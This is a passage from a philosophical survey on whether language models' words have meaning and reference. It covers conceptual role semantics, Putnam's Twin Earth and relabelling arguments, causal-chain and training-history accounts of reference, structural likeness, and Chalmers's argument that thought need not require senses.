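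$$\text{TRUE} = \lambda x.\lambda y.\,x \qquad \text{FALSE} = \lambda x.\lambda y.\,y \qquad \text{AND} = \lambda p.\lambda q.\,p\;q\;p$$

TRUE takes two inputs and returns the one on the left. FALSE takes two inputs and returns the one on the right. AND takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, and then applies $p$ to $q$ and $p$. Here is what happens to "true and false":

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AND}\;\text{TRUE}\;\text{FALSE} &= (\lambda p.\lambda q.\,p\;q\;p)\;\text{TRUE}\;\text{FALSE} \\
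&\to \text{TRUE}\;\text{FALSE}\;\text{TRUE} \\
&= (\lambda x.\lambda y.\,x)\;\text{FALSE}\;\text{TRUE} \\
&\to \text{FALSE}
\end{aligned}$$

The arrows mark where a function takes its inputs. Two TRUEs give TRUE, and the other two combinations give FALSE, as they should for "and". The expression for TRUE returns the input on the left, which has nothing to do with truth. It is rightly called TRUE only because of how it combines with the other two expressions.

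Piantadosi and Hill suggest that training could lead a neural network to do something similar. Its internal states would come to interact in the same pattern as the concepts in some domain, and would then have the roles of those concepts. Piantadosi and Hill cite earlier work in which Piantadosi showed how a learner could build logic, lists, trees and numbers this way without starting with any of them.

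The same example can also help the critics. Suppose we swap the names, so that the function returning the right input is now TRUE and the one returning the left input is FALSE. The third expression now gives TRUE whenever at least one of its inputs is TRUE, so it has become OR, although nothing inside the system has changed. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* raises the same problem with arithmetic, arguing that a single encoded computation can count as either addition or multiplication.

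Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar objection. For the sake of argument, they grant that roles give logical words their meanings and that language models follow the rules for "and". But those rules are templates with blanks, such as "from A and B, infer 'A and B'". In their view, "and" expresses conjunction only if what fills the blanks can be true or false, and they deny that a model's outputs can be either.

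The wider role that Harman describes offers a way to tell AND from OR. People believe and act on sentences they take to be true and reject those they take to be false, which gives a reason to call one of the two functions TRUE. A language model has at most a limited version of this role. It may be more likely to write sentences that it represents as true, or to rely on them in later steps. How much this narrows the interpretation depends on how the model works. Appealing to this role also goes beyond the lambda calculus, where the symbols affect only one another.

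### Recovering a system from one measurement

Piantadosi and Hill use an analogy from physics to answer the objection that text seems to record very little of thought. In 1980, Norman Packard and colleagues showed that measuring one variable is sometimes enough to reconstruct a system with many changing variables. The mathematician Floris Takens proved a theorem about this in 1981.

A pendulum shows how it works. Its state at any moment consists of a position and a velocity. If you know only that it is at the bottom of its swing, you can't tell which way it is moving. But if you also know that it was slightly to the left a moment ago, you can tell that it is moving to the right. Past readings of one variable can stand in for a variable that nobody measured. In general, one takes a reading $x$ at regular intervals of length $\tau$ and makes a list of the last $k$ readings:

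$$\big(x(t),\; x(t-\tau),\; x(t-2\tau),\; \ldots,\; x(t-(k-1)\tau)\big)$$

Takens showed that if the system's possible states form a smooth, bounded space of $d$ dimensions, then $2d+1$ readings are typically enough to identify the state. For a pendulum, $d$ is 2, so five readings are enough.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The system must follow a fixed rule, so that its present state determines its next one. The measurements must vary smoothly with the state, contain no noise, and be of a suitable kind. If you measure only the pendulum's height, for example, you can't tell whether it is on the left or the right, however long you watch, because the height changes in the same way on both sides.

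Text fails to meet these conditions in several ways. A person's state of mind does not determine their next sentence, which may depend on whether the telephone rings. A large body of text comes from millions of people with different beliefs and habits, so it does not record a single system. Words are separate symbols and do not vary smoothly. Nobody knows how many dimensions human thought has, or whether the number is fixed. Writers also regularly leave out what everybody knows, so recovering some facts from text may be as hard as telling which side the pendulum is on from its height.

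Even a perfect reconstruction would preserve only the relations among the system's states. It would not reveal what kind of system it was, since some electrical circuits oscillate in the same pattern as a gently swinging pendulum. Someone who thinks meaning consists of relations can accept this, but a critic who thinks it also requires reference will say that the important part is missing. Piantadosi and Hill use the analogy to argue only that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could work out from text. The analogy supports that conclusion, but it does not show that text contains enough information to recover human concepts.

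Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measured some of what text leaves out. They were interested in what a speaker intends on a particular occasion. If a builder shouts "Slab!", for example, the intended meaning is that someone should bring one. Let $M$ be the intended meaning, $U$ the speaker's words and $C$ the context. $H$ measures uncertainty, and $I$ measures how much of it one thing removes about another:

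$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The left side is how uncertain a listener would be about the meaning from the words alone. The right side splits this uncertainty into the part that would remain even with the context and the part that the context would remove. A system that has only the words cannot remove either part, however much text its developers trained it on.

Cheng and Cotterell tested this on Mandarin, in which speakers often leave out pronouns. They used about 905,000 short lines of television subtitles, about a fifth of which had a missing pronoun. They estimated that the highest possible accuracy in identifying the intended pronoun from the line alone was about 93%. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time. Classifiers that used the internal states of six language models, three of them multimodal,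 did not do much better than this rule.

This shows that data can limit what a model works out about a speaker's meaning. But a person who reads a single subtitle without knowing what is happening on screen faces the same limit. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as context, and a longer text often includes it. A reader can also learn how "you" and "I" work without identifying every missing pronoun. The limit is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that models can recover what speakers intend than for the claim that they can learn conceptual roles.

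### Inference or co-occurrence

The weakest step in the argument is the move from predicting sentences to having inferential roles, because a network might learn only which words tend to occur near each other or in similar contexts. For example, "hot" and "cold" both fit into "The soup is too …", so a system that relied only on shared contexts would treat them as similar. But their inferential roles conflict, since anyone who accepts that the soup is hot should deny that it is cold.

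It isn't obvious that prediction would teach a network this sort of thing. Writers seldom contradict themselves or state the obvious, so "Felix is a cat" is unlikely to be followed by either "and he is not an animal" or "and he is an animal". The probability of a continuation alone therefore doesn't show whether it follows from the earlier sentence or contradicts it. A network would have to rely on less direct evidence, such as people saying something is true of all animals and then assuming it is true of cats.

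William Merrill and colleagues proved in 2021, as Cheng and Cotterell report, that for some possible languages even a perfect learner with unlimited text could not work out which expressions have the same meaning. The proof concerns a class of languages in which meaning depends on context. It shows that text is not guaranteed to reveal meaning, but leaves open how much English text reveals in practice.

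Piantadosi and Hill regard this as an empirical question, and in 2022 they thought the evidence supported a "promising, partial" yes. Some of that evidence doesn't distinguish inference from co-occurrence. For instance, researchers had matched words across two languages without a dictionary by comparing how the words in each language were arranged. This shows that vocabularies share a structure, but co-occurrence alone might produce it. Another study found that larger models' knowledge of a subject affected their answers to logic problems, as people's does, but a system that relied on associations could show the same effect.

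Later models provide better evidence because, as Søgaard (2025) points out in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, they match or exceed people at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They cannot do this by memory alone, because they are too small to store all their training text and because they can handle new sentences. Judging that buying a car means buying a vehicle requires knowing that cars are vehicles. Søgaard thinks even critics who say models have only syntax would, if pressed, grant them inferential meaning and deny them only reference.

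This argument rules out pure memorisation, but a network could still generalise from patterns that usually accompany valid inferences without representing what follows from what. Søgaard acknowledges a similar difficulty, that a model that distinguishes verbs from nouns may look very much like one that distinguishes processes from things. His test for inferential meaning is whether a model has a broad, interpretable map of how concepts are related. But he allows that a database such as WordNet, which lists relations among English words, could be such a map. WordNet records that cars are vehicles, but it does not infer anything from this. Harman and Block require a concept's relations to affect what the system then thinks or does.

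*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that conceptual role semantics applies to language models at all, because their processing does not resemble what the theory describes. This objection is more serious for some versions of the theory than for others. If a role is a set of tendencies, like those that gave the arrow its meaning in the example about Felix, a very unfamiliar mechanism could still produce it. But Block's version also assumes that thoughts have parts that can recombine, as words do in sentences. In 2023, *Symbols and grounding in large language models* still considered whether neural networks could encode such structure an open question, and reported that they routinely failed at logical inference. These failures are much less common now, but correct answers do not show how a network arrives at them.

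Harman's distinction between implication and inference suggests a more direct test. Implication is a relation between statements, whereas inference is a process in which someone changes their mind. A model that labels "Felix is an animal" as following from "Felix is a cat" has classified an implication correctly. To test for inference, researchers could change the model's internal representation of Felix from a cat to a trout and see whether its other answers changed to match. Its answers should now imply that Felix has gills and lives in water, even if nobody had mentioned either. Hanna and Ameisen's planning experiments used this general method, but they measured effects on word choice, and a conceptual role requires effects on the model's conclusions. The evidence from performance makes it likely that large models have learned many inferential roles, at least in part, but experiments that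 alter a model's internal states would show more clearly which ones.

### Language without representation

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz goes further than Piantadosi and Hill, who keep reference as an optional part of meaning, and drops the idea that language represents the world. A model stores each word as a position relative to other words, with "no content at the address", yet can still produce language. Barenholtz concludes that language is "autogenerative", in that it contains the structure needed to produce more of itself. On this account, a word's meaning comes from its part in producing further language, imagery and eventually coordinated action. *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026) notes that Barenholtz extends the account to perception and imagery but does not claim that the brain literally is a language model.

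The success of language models is good evidence that text contains enough structure to generate more text, but it does not explain how the structure got there. A reader can predict later entries in a table of past eclipses because the table is regular, and it is regular because the people who compiled it watched the sky. Piantadosi and Hill can explain such regularities by saying that people's concepts shaped what they wrote. If language does not represent anything, it is much harder to explain why the next entry in the table so often matches the next eclipse.

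## Whether words can refer without the speaker's own senses

If "Moon" in a model's output refers to nothing, the date the model gives for the next eclipse is neither right nor wrong until a reader interprets it. Two arguments by Putnam show why conceptual roles may not be enough to settle what words refer to.

### Twin Earth

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies Putnam's Twin Earth example, from *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), to language models. Twin Earth is a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Nobody could tell the two liquids apart by looking, tasting or washing. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would use "water" in the same sentences and draw the same conclusions from them. Yet the woman's word would refer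 to H₂O and her double's to XYZ. A visitor from Earth who knew the chemistry could truthfully report that Twin Earth has no water. The meaning of "water" didn't change when chemists worked out what water is made of, because they discovered a fact about water.

The two women have the same conceptual role for "water", at least if that role includes only what happens inside their bodies, so it cannot determine what the word refers to. The example is also a problem for the view that sensations give words their reference. Each woman has seen, touched and tasted the liquid around her, and their sensations were alike. Their words refer to different things because they, and the people they learned the word from, lived among different liquids.

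### The relabelling problem

In his other argument, Putnam keeps the surroundings the same and changes which things the words refer to. The table below shows a tiny language with three names and two other expressions. The middle column gives their ordinary reference. The right-hand column replaces every mention of Oslo with Rome, Rome with Cairo, and Cairo with Oslo.

| Expression | Ordinary reference | Reference after relabelling |
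|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Cairo |
| "Cairo" | Cairo | Oslo |
| "is north of" | Oslo to Rome, Oslo to Cairo, Rome to Cairo | Rome to Cairo, Rome to Oslo, Cairo to Oslo |
| "is in Africa" | Cairo | Oslo |

"Oslo is north of Rome" is still true. "Oslo" now refers to Rome and "Rome" to Cairo, and the pair Rome to Cairo is on the new list for "is north of". "Cairo is in Africa" is true because "Cairo" now refers to Oslo, the one thing to which "is in Africa" applies. "Rome is north of Oslo" was false and stays false. The trick works for any language of this kind. Let $I$ assign each expression its ordinary reference, and let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of the things in the world. Then for any names $a$ and $b$ and any relation word $R$:

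$$\big(I(a),\, I(b)\big) \in I(R) \iff \big(\pi(I(a)),\, \pi(I(b))\big) \in \pi(I(R))$$

The left side is the condition for the sentence to be true before the reshuffling, and the right side is the condition afterwards. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so every valid inference remains valid. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* gives a more famous version, in which "cat" refers to cherries and what the other words refer to changes to compensate.

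In 1981 Putnam extended the argument to merely possible situations. Suppose that when a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. When a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words have their usual reference. In all other situations, both refer to quarks. "A cat is on a mat" is still true in exactly the same situations as before. So even complete knowledge of when each sentence would be true does not fix what its words refer to.

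In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis held that a description can give a new word its reference if most of the language already refers, as "horse" and "stripes" do for Harnad's "zebra". He agreed that a whole language cannot get its reference this way at once, because there are no old words to start from. A text-only model also begins training without any words that already refer. Piantadosi and Hill suggested that someone with the right relations between concepts can work out what a word refers to, but this seems to require that some of the other words already refer.

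An obvious reply to Putnam is that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to use the word. Putnam answered that the word "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other. His critics think this misses the point, because the causal relation itself fixes the reference, however anyone describes it, and no description can replace it. The problem arises for people's sentences as much as for a model's, and Putnam did not conclude that people fail to refer. If people do refer, something rules out the reading on which "cat" refers to cherries, and the question is whether a text-only model can have it too.

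### Reference inherited from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a text-only model receives more than form, because the words in its training data have histories that connect them to things in the world.

Their main example is Luke, a student in a logic class who has just read a one-sentence article crediting Giuseppe Peano with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. He knows nothing else about Peano, and he texts the news to a friend. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is a false claim about Peano, even though Luke has never met him, could not tell him from Gödel, and used his eyes only to read the article.

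On Kripke's account, people gave Peano his name, others picked it up from them, and a chain of speakers passed it on to Luke. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if they call an elm a beech, they have made a mistake about beeches. By contrast, if ants happen to trace a sentence about Peano in the sand, their marks are not part of any such chain.

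Suppose a model learns from the sentence that Luke read and then repeats the error. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its word "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to the linguistic community whose uses of the name go back to him. They do not claim to have shown that it belongs, but they think its fluency is evidence that it does, and that it would be unfair to demand more of a model than of a child. A child who uses a name successfully may have at most an implicit intention to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have even that intention, which is the subject of the dispute about missing intentions. They also leave open whether the model itself refers, as distinct from its words.

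This account answers the relabelling problem well. The chain behind "Oslo" leads to Oslo, not Rome, however well Rome would fit. The account assumes that earlier speakers managed to refer, but anyone who thinks people refer must assume that.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that isolation does not prevent reference by imagining Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. In time he writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" and remarks about Peano. Most people would probably say that he has joined the community of speakers and is writing about Peano. The example is persuasive about isolation but less so about language models, because Izzy has a human brain and his plea to get out suggests that he wants something. Readers may count him as a speaker for those reasons and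 not because of the chain that links his words to Peano.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply from the opposing tradition, which explains meaning by what goes on inside speakers. They accept something like the causal account for names and for words for substances, such as "water", but point out that these are a small part of a language. "Democracy" and "love" have histories too, but in their view those histories lead back to concepts rather than objects. "Here" refers to where the speaker is, and it is not clear where a language model is. Who "us" and "them" refer to depends on whom the speaker has in mind.

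Descriptions of events raise another problem. If John and James are chasing each other, we can say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. If both sentences describe the same event, that event was both skilful and unskilful. Baggio and Murphy conclude that such sentences reflect how people conceive of events, and that no history of the word "skilfully" could lead back to a matching part of the world. One could reply that there were two chases, but would then have to explain why it seemed natural to count one.

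Another, weaker objection is that models process tokens, and a token such as "lessness", from "motionlessness", is not the kind of thing that has a history of use. But a telegram can be about Peano even though the telegraph breaks his name into dots and dashes, which have no history of referring to him either.

Baggio and Murphy's most basic objection is that words never refer. People use words to refer, they argue, and models lack the mental equipment to do so. They see that this could be awkward, because if nothing in a model's biography of Peano refers to him, its errors would be errors only on some reader's interpretation. So they propose that a model's text can be *about* something, such as electrons, without the model referring to it. The text has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it. By that test alone, though, a trail of ants that happened to spell out a sentence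 naming Peano would also be about him, since a person who wrote that sentence would be writing about him. To exclude the ants, one has to add a condition on how the text came about, and the history of the model's training data is an obvious candidate.

A camera would add very little to inherited reference. Luke's senses are excellent, but they don't connect him with Peano. A camera could help with words that inheritance doesn't cover, such as "here" and "that one", which could refer to the camera's location and what it is pointing at. It might also let a model take part in naming something new, but the model would still need to belong to a community for anyone else to inherit the name.

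### Reference from a history of training

Even if all this is right about words, we can still ask whether anything inside the model is about Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière address that question in their work on the "vector grounding problem", which is Harnad's problem restated for networks that compute with lists of numbers. They think only referential grounding solves it, except perhaps for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their inferential role.

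Their answer borrows from theories of how states of an animal's brain come to represent things. A state represents something if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. Evolution, learning or training preserved it because it carried that information and the system used it.

The selection requirement makes error possible. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because detecting edges was useful. When certain optical illusions make these cells respond where there is no edge, they misrepresent, because they fail to do what they were selected to do. Smoke without fire is not an error, because smoke was not selected to indicate fire.

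Coelho Mollo and Millière think a text-only model can carry information about the world indirectly, because writers' observations shape what they write, and that text shapes the model. Most people's connection to enriched uranium is similarly indirect, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. It is harder to show that training selected the model for carrying information about the world, because next-token prediction seems to reward only success with words.

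The later training on answers that people have ranked offers one such history, because people usually rank answers partly on factual accuracy. Whether "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is accurate depends on facts about Australia. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model answer correctly, that state has acquired the function of tracking a fact about the world. The model need not be especially reliable. When it gets a fact wrong, the state has failed to do what training selected it for, and so it misrepresents that fact.

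People can reward only what seems accurate to them, which is a difficulty for this argument. A state that tracked the raters' beliefs would survive training as well as one that tracked the facts, and better where the raters were mistaken. So the argument works best where raters check the answers or know the subject well. A reward for computer code that runs correctly does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it is only a reason to think that a model's states are about code, not that they are about things like lemons.

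More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can be enough in limited domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network with limited capacity does better to represent the situation than to memorise the descriptions. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2023 that its internal states encoded the position of the pieces. Neel Nanda and colleagues then altered those states so that they encoded one of the opponent's pieces as the network's own, and the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. So the network was using the encoded board to predict moves, which explains why training preserved the encoding. But Othello has fixed rules and only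 a few kinds of object, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not assume that their argument applies as neatly to ordinary text.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but thinks the problem remains unsolved. One reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary of their work asks how their theory distinguishes a language model from much simpler machines. Engineers tune the controllers in ordinary machinery so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, so on this theory those states may well represent temperature or pressure. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the theory doesn't imply that the controller understands anything, but it does show that its conditions for representation are easy to meet.

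If training preserved a state because it carried information about Oslo, the state is about Oslo. Relabelling it as being about something unrelated does not help explain why training preserved it. There may still be closely related candidates for what the state is about, such as Oslo and what raters believe about Oslo. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the traditional worry about exactly determinate content is misguided for a scientific theory. They also suggest that a model's states might represent features of the world that don't match any human concept.

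The theory also explains why Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither a camera nor a robot's body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. They imagine a network that learns to predict recordings of everything people see, hear, feel and do over a lifetime. Its representation of "football" would be richly linked to kicking and to the sight of a pitch, but the network would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, as a text-only model does. They grant that these records would contain much more information about the world than text does, which makes the difference one of degree.

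Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP, which was trained on images and text together, is a poor candidate for reference because nothing in its training selects for representing the world accurately. A chatbot trained on text and on judgements of accuracy is a better candidate. SayCan, which uses a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, is no better than CLIP. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to the model's reference. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss in 2026, are different. Their training combines images, language and records of movement, and it preserves some internal states because they help the robot to act successfully. A camera can therefore contribute a great deal to reference if training makes the system's success depend on what the camera shows.

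### Reference through likeness of structure

Søgaard thinks that a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, can refer in much the way a railway map does. The map shows stations in the same order as the real ones, even though it doesn't look like a railway. Similarly, the embedding for "dog" is nothing like a dog, but the arrangement of many embeddings may resemble the arrangement of the things they represent, with "red" closer to "orange" than to "green". If the two arrangements are alike enough, one can align them to find which word goes with which thing. Researchers have tested this by matching models of text with models of images.

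Søgaard distinguishes weak from strong reference. A word has weak reference if it connects to some representation of the world, such as the arrangement of images in a vision model, and strong reference if it connects to the world itself. He claims the evidence supports at least weak reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière would object that weak reference is only a link between two representations.

Relabelling is a particularly serious threat to this view because it leaves structure unchanged. The mathematician Max Newman raised a version of the problem in 1928. Someone who knows only that some things have a certain structure knows almost nothing except how many things there are, since any large enough collection has relations with that structure. Søgaard replies that a model's structure is not arbitrary, because training and design fix how to measure distance between embeddings, and the relations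 that matter are ones people can recognise, such as being near something or being a kind of something.

The relabelling of the three cities worked because "is north of" was free to change along with the names. If the phrase must refer to the real relation, the relabelling fails, because "Rome is north of Cairo" would then mean that Cairo is north of Oslo, which is false. Requiring the real distances to match also helps. It is about 2,000 kilometres from Oslo to Rome, 2,100 from Rome to Cairo and 3,700 from Oslo to Cairo, and only the correct assignment of names preserves all three figures exactly. But swapping Oslo and Cairo gets them almost right, so a rough likeness can fail to rule out the swap, and Søgaard himself says that the match between models and the world is at best imperfect. Adding Madrid and Tokyo would reveal the error, so the case for likeness of structure improves as the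 number of words and relations grows.

One still has to explain why the real relation counts and the contrived one does not. If it counts because people find it easy to interpret, the model's reference depends on interpreters again. Søgaard takes a better answer from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A likeness of structure gives content to a system's states if the system relies on the likeness and the likeness explains the system's success. Real geography explains why a model answers questions about cities correctly, since travellers and mapmakers wrote about real geography. The contrived relation does not explain this success. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that choosing the best explanation depends on what the person explaining finds simple or useful, but Shea's answer is still much stronger than an appeal to structure alone. It also makes history relevant again, because the likeness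 is no accident only if the world helped to shape the text.

A camera would help by supplying known pairs of images and names. If a model's map of cities could be upside down, one correctly labeled photograph might settle which way up it goes. When two arrangements match perfectly, a few known pairs are enough to align the rest. Photographs would also add relations that writers rarely mention. On Søgaard's terms, though, linking words to images secures only weak reference, because images are representations too.

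### Who holds which view

Søgaard sorts the published views into five standard positions and adds his own. "Inferential meaning" here is meaning that comes from relations among expressions.

| What the models' words have | Where reference comes from | Some defenders |
|---|---|---|
| No meaning | nowhere | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Inferential meaning only | nowhere | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
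| Inferential meaning and reference | likeness of structure | Søgaard's earlier work |
| Inferential meaning and reference | chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald |
| Inferential meaning, with reference for chatbots only | learning from human feedback | Patrick Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Inferential meaning and reference | both structure and outside causes | Søgaard |

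Some of these labels fit badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text alone can produce reference in limited domains, so they do not restrict reference to chatbots. Baggio and Murphy doubt that models have the cognitive systems needed to give meaning to a broad range of expressions, so their view is less favorable to models than the table suggests.

Søgaard objects that the chatbots-only view can treat identical models differently. Suppose a model is already so good at conversation that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The model is the same before and after this training, yet on this view its words would refer only afterwards. If people then copied both files, some copies would refer and others would not, which Søgaard finds absurd. But anyone persuaded by Twin Earth already accepts that two speakers can be alike inside and refer to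 different things because of their histories. The example counts against the view but doesn't show that the view contradicts itself.

He also thinks that chains of communication are too permissive a test. If contact with human text were enough, a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would count as understanding language. This is a good argument against treating the chain as sufficient for understanding. But Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is only about reference, which they think is surprisingly easy to achieve, and they could deny that such a model belongs to a linguistic community.

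Søgaard's own proposal is that different types of words get their reference in different ways. Colour words get theirs most naturally from structure, because part of being red is being closer to orange than to green. Proper names get theirs from chains of communication, because Peano's place among other mathematicians has almost nothing to do with why the name refers to him. The history of a name can also help when structural similarity barely distinguishes Oslo from Cairo, by settling which city the name refers to. That history does not guarantee that a model has learned anything true about either city, so checking this requires looking at the structure inside the model.

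## What a thinker with few or no senses could understand

A model's word "Peano" may refer to Peano even if the model has no thoughts about him. Critics who hold that thinking requires senses would say that a text-only model has no thoughts at all. Chalmers argued against them in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association in January 2023. He claimed that a lack of senses would not by itself stop language models from thinking, but he did not try to show that they do think.

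### The sense-thought thesis

Chalmers argues against what he calls the sense-thought thesis, that anyone who thinks must be able to sense or have been able to earlier. The thesis allows for someone who loses every sense and goes on thinking with concepts they already had. It is also not refuted by people who cannot form mental images. They are evidence against David Hume's view that thinking consists of having images, but thinking could still start with perception, as an interviewee told the magazine Nautilus.

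The thesis can be about humans or about every possible thinker. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas accepted it for humans but believed God could think without senses. Machines are not human, so only the broader version counts against them.

Chalmers defines a sense broadly, as anything that takes in information from outside, produces sensory experience or represents things in an image-like way. Awareness of where one's limbs are counts as a sense, but awareness of one's own thoughts does not. The broad definition makes it easier for a thinker to qualify as having a sense, so it favours the thesis he wants to refute, that thinking requires the capacity to sense.

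### The floating man and the pure thinker

In the eleventh century the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in the air. His eyes are covered, he feels no breeze, and his limbs are spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed, but not that he had limbs or that anything existed outside him. On a common interpretation, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Matthew of Aquasparta, a later medieval philosopher, used the example to argue that self-awareness does not require sensory knowledge.

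The floating man still has eyes and could touch his own hand, so he has senses that he isn't using. Chalmers therefore imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images. He doubts that any human has ever been one. A person born without a single working sense, including the bodily ones, would very likely never develop the ability to think. His claim is that a pure thinker of some kind is possible, perhaps an AI system, and he argues for it in three steps:

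1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least at first sight. We can imagine a system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.
2. Whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. There is no such reason in this case.

The second step has an exception. Before chemistry, people could have imagined water without hydrogen, but water turned out to be H₂O, so nothing without hydrogen could be water. Similarly, scientists might discover that all human thinking consists of some underlying process that requires senses. A system without that process would then only be doing something like thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the word "thinking" works this way, since we would say that a Martian thinks even if its mind worked very differently from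 ours. He adds that schminking would be about as good as thinking.

### Theories that might rule out a pure thinker

Chalmers examines whether five theories of the mind give a reason to think that a pure thinker, one with no senses, is impossible. Each theory has a weak version, which applies to some thoughts, and a strong version, which applies to all of them. Only a strong version would rule out a pure thinker, and he finds the strong versions much less plausible than the weak ones.

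Strong concept empiricism holds that sensory experience or sensory representation is part of every concept, which is easier to accept for "red" than for "two". The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have defended this view for people, but Chalmers thinks the evidence favours a mixed view, in which mathematical concepts are largely independent of any one sense. Evidence about people is also weak evidence about other thinkers, and even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have concepts that are not sensory.

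Strong externalism is the view that all thought depends partly on the thinker's relations to its surroundings. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is a good argument for this in the case of "water". The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that someone can have almost any concept, even "two", by deferring to how other people use the word. Chalmers replies that this is one way to have the concept of two, but nothing shows it is the only way. A thinker that defers to nobody could still judge that two plus two is four.

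A third theory is the extended mind, which David Chalmers and Andy Clark proposed in 1998. They argued that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if it does the job that memory does for other people. This comparison assumes that some thinking happens without a notebook, so it cannot show that all thinking depends on outside tools.

The remaining two theories hold that all thinking involves the body or bodily movement. Chalmers grants that arithmetic may require mental action, but sees little reason to think it requires the ability to move. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) also argues that a body is unnecessary but, unlike Chalmers, treats grounding as necessary. It defines an intelligent agent as one that has motivation, can predict events, understands causes and learns from experience, and argues that each of these requires grounding but not a body. Both positions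 could be right, because a being that did nothing but prove theorems might think without being intelligent in this sense.

Chalmers admits that these replies are quick and that someone may yet discover a hidden link between thinking and sensing. The first step of his argument has a more immediate weakness. We can easily imagine a machine whose states an observer could read as a proof about prime numbers, but to imagine that the machine is *thinking* about prime numbers, we have to add that its states have that content, which critics dispute. The argument puts pressure on critics to say what is missing, but a critic who has an independent reason to deny that the states have content can reject the argument at its first step.

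### What a pure thinker could think

If pure thinkers are possible, they could think about more than arithmetic. Chalmers sees no obstacle to their thinking "I think, therefore I am", which needs only the concepts of oneself, thinking and logical consequence. He also allows pure thinkers concepts such as "part", "cause", "law", "chance" and "truth". With these, a pure thinker could have thoughts about the world outside it, such as that another thinker exists, that something causes its thoughts, or that there are three quantities related by a certain law. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might even develop a small science of their causes.

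A thinker with no senses could not fully possess the concepts of red, pain or loudness. Its concepts of bodily actions such as dancing would also be incomplete, and it would not know how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers thinks part of our concept of space comes from perceiving space, so such a thinker could have a mathematical concept of space but perhaps not the ordinary one. The concept of time may be easier to acquire, since a being that observed its own thoughts would notice that they came one after another. The thinker could never think "that one" about a thing in front of it. It also could not have the ordinary concept of Barack Obama, though it could think that somebody fits a certain description.

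Chalmers concludes that a pure thinker would mostly grasp structure, or how things relate to one another. In the slides for his address, *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), he compares such a thinker to a person with red-green colour blindness, who lacks the sensory concept of red but can still understand where red belongs among the colours.

Chalmers's view resembles Piantadosi and Hill's, because the content of a pure thinker's thoughts comes largely from the role that its concepts play. But Piantadosi and Hill offer conceptual role as an alternative to content that consists of reference or truth conditions, while Chalmers holds that a pure thinker's thoughts have truth conditions. For example, its thought that something causes its thoughts is true if something does cause them, and false otherwise.

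A pure thinker can therefore be right or wrong about the world, but only if it can think about laws of nature, and Chalmers has to explain how it could. Suppose it thinks that three quantities are related in a certain pattern. If any relation counts, the thought is almost bound to be true, for the reason Newman gave in 1928. It is a real hypothesis only if the thinker means a relation that is a law of nature. Chalmers argues that "law" and "cause" can have their meaning without outside contact, because it is hard to construct a Twin Earth case for them. That answers one of Putnam's arguments, but not his relabelling argument, which applies to "law" and "cause" as much as to "cat".

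### Whether inference can create content

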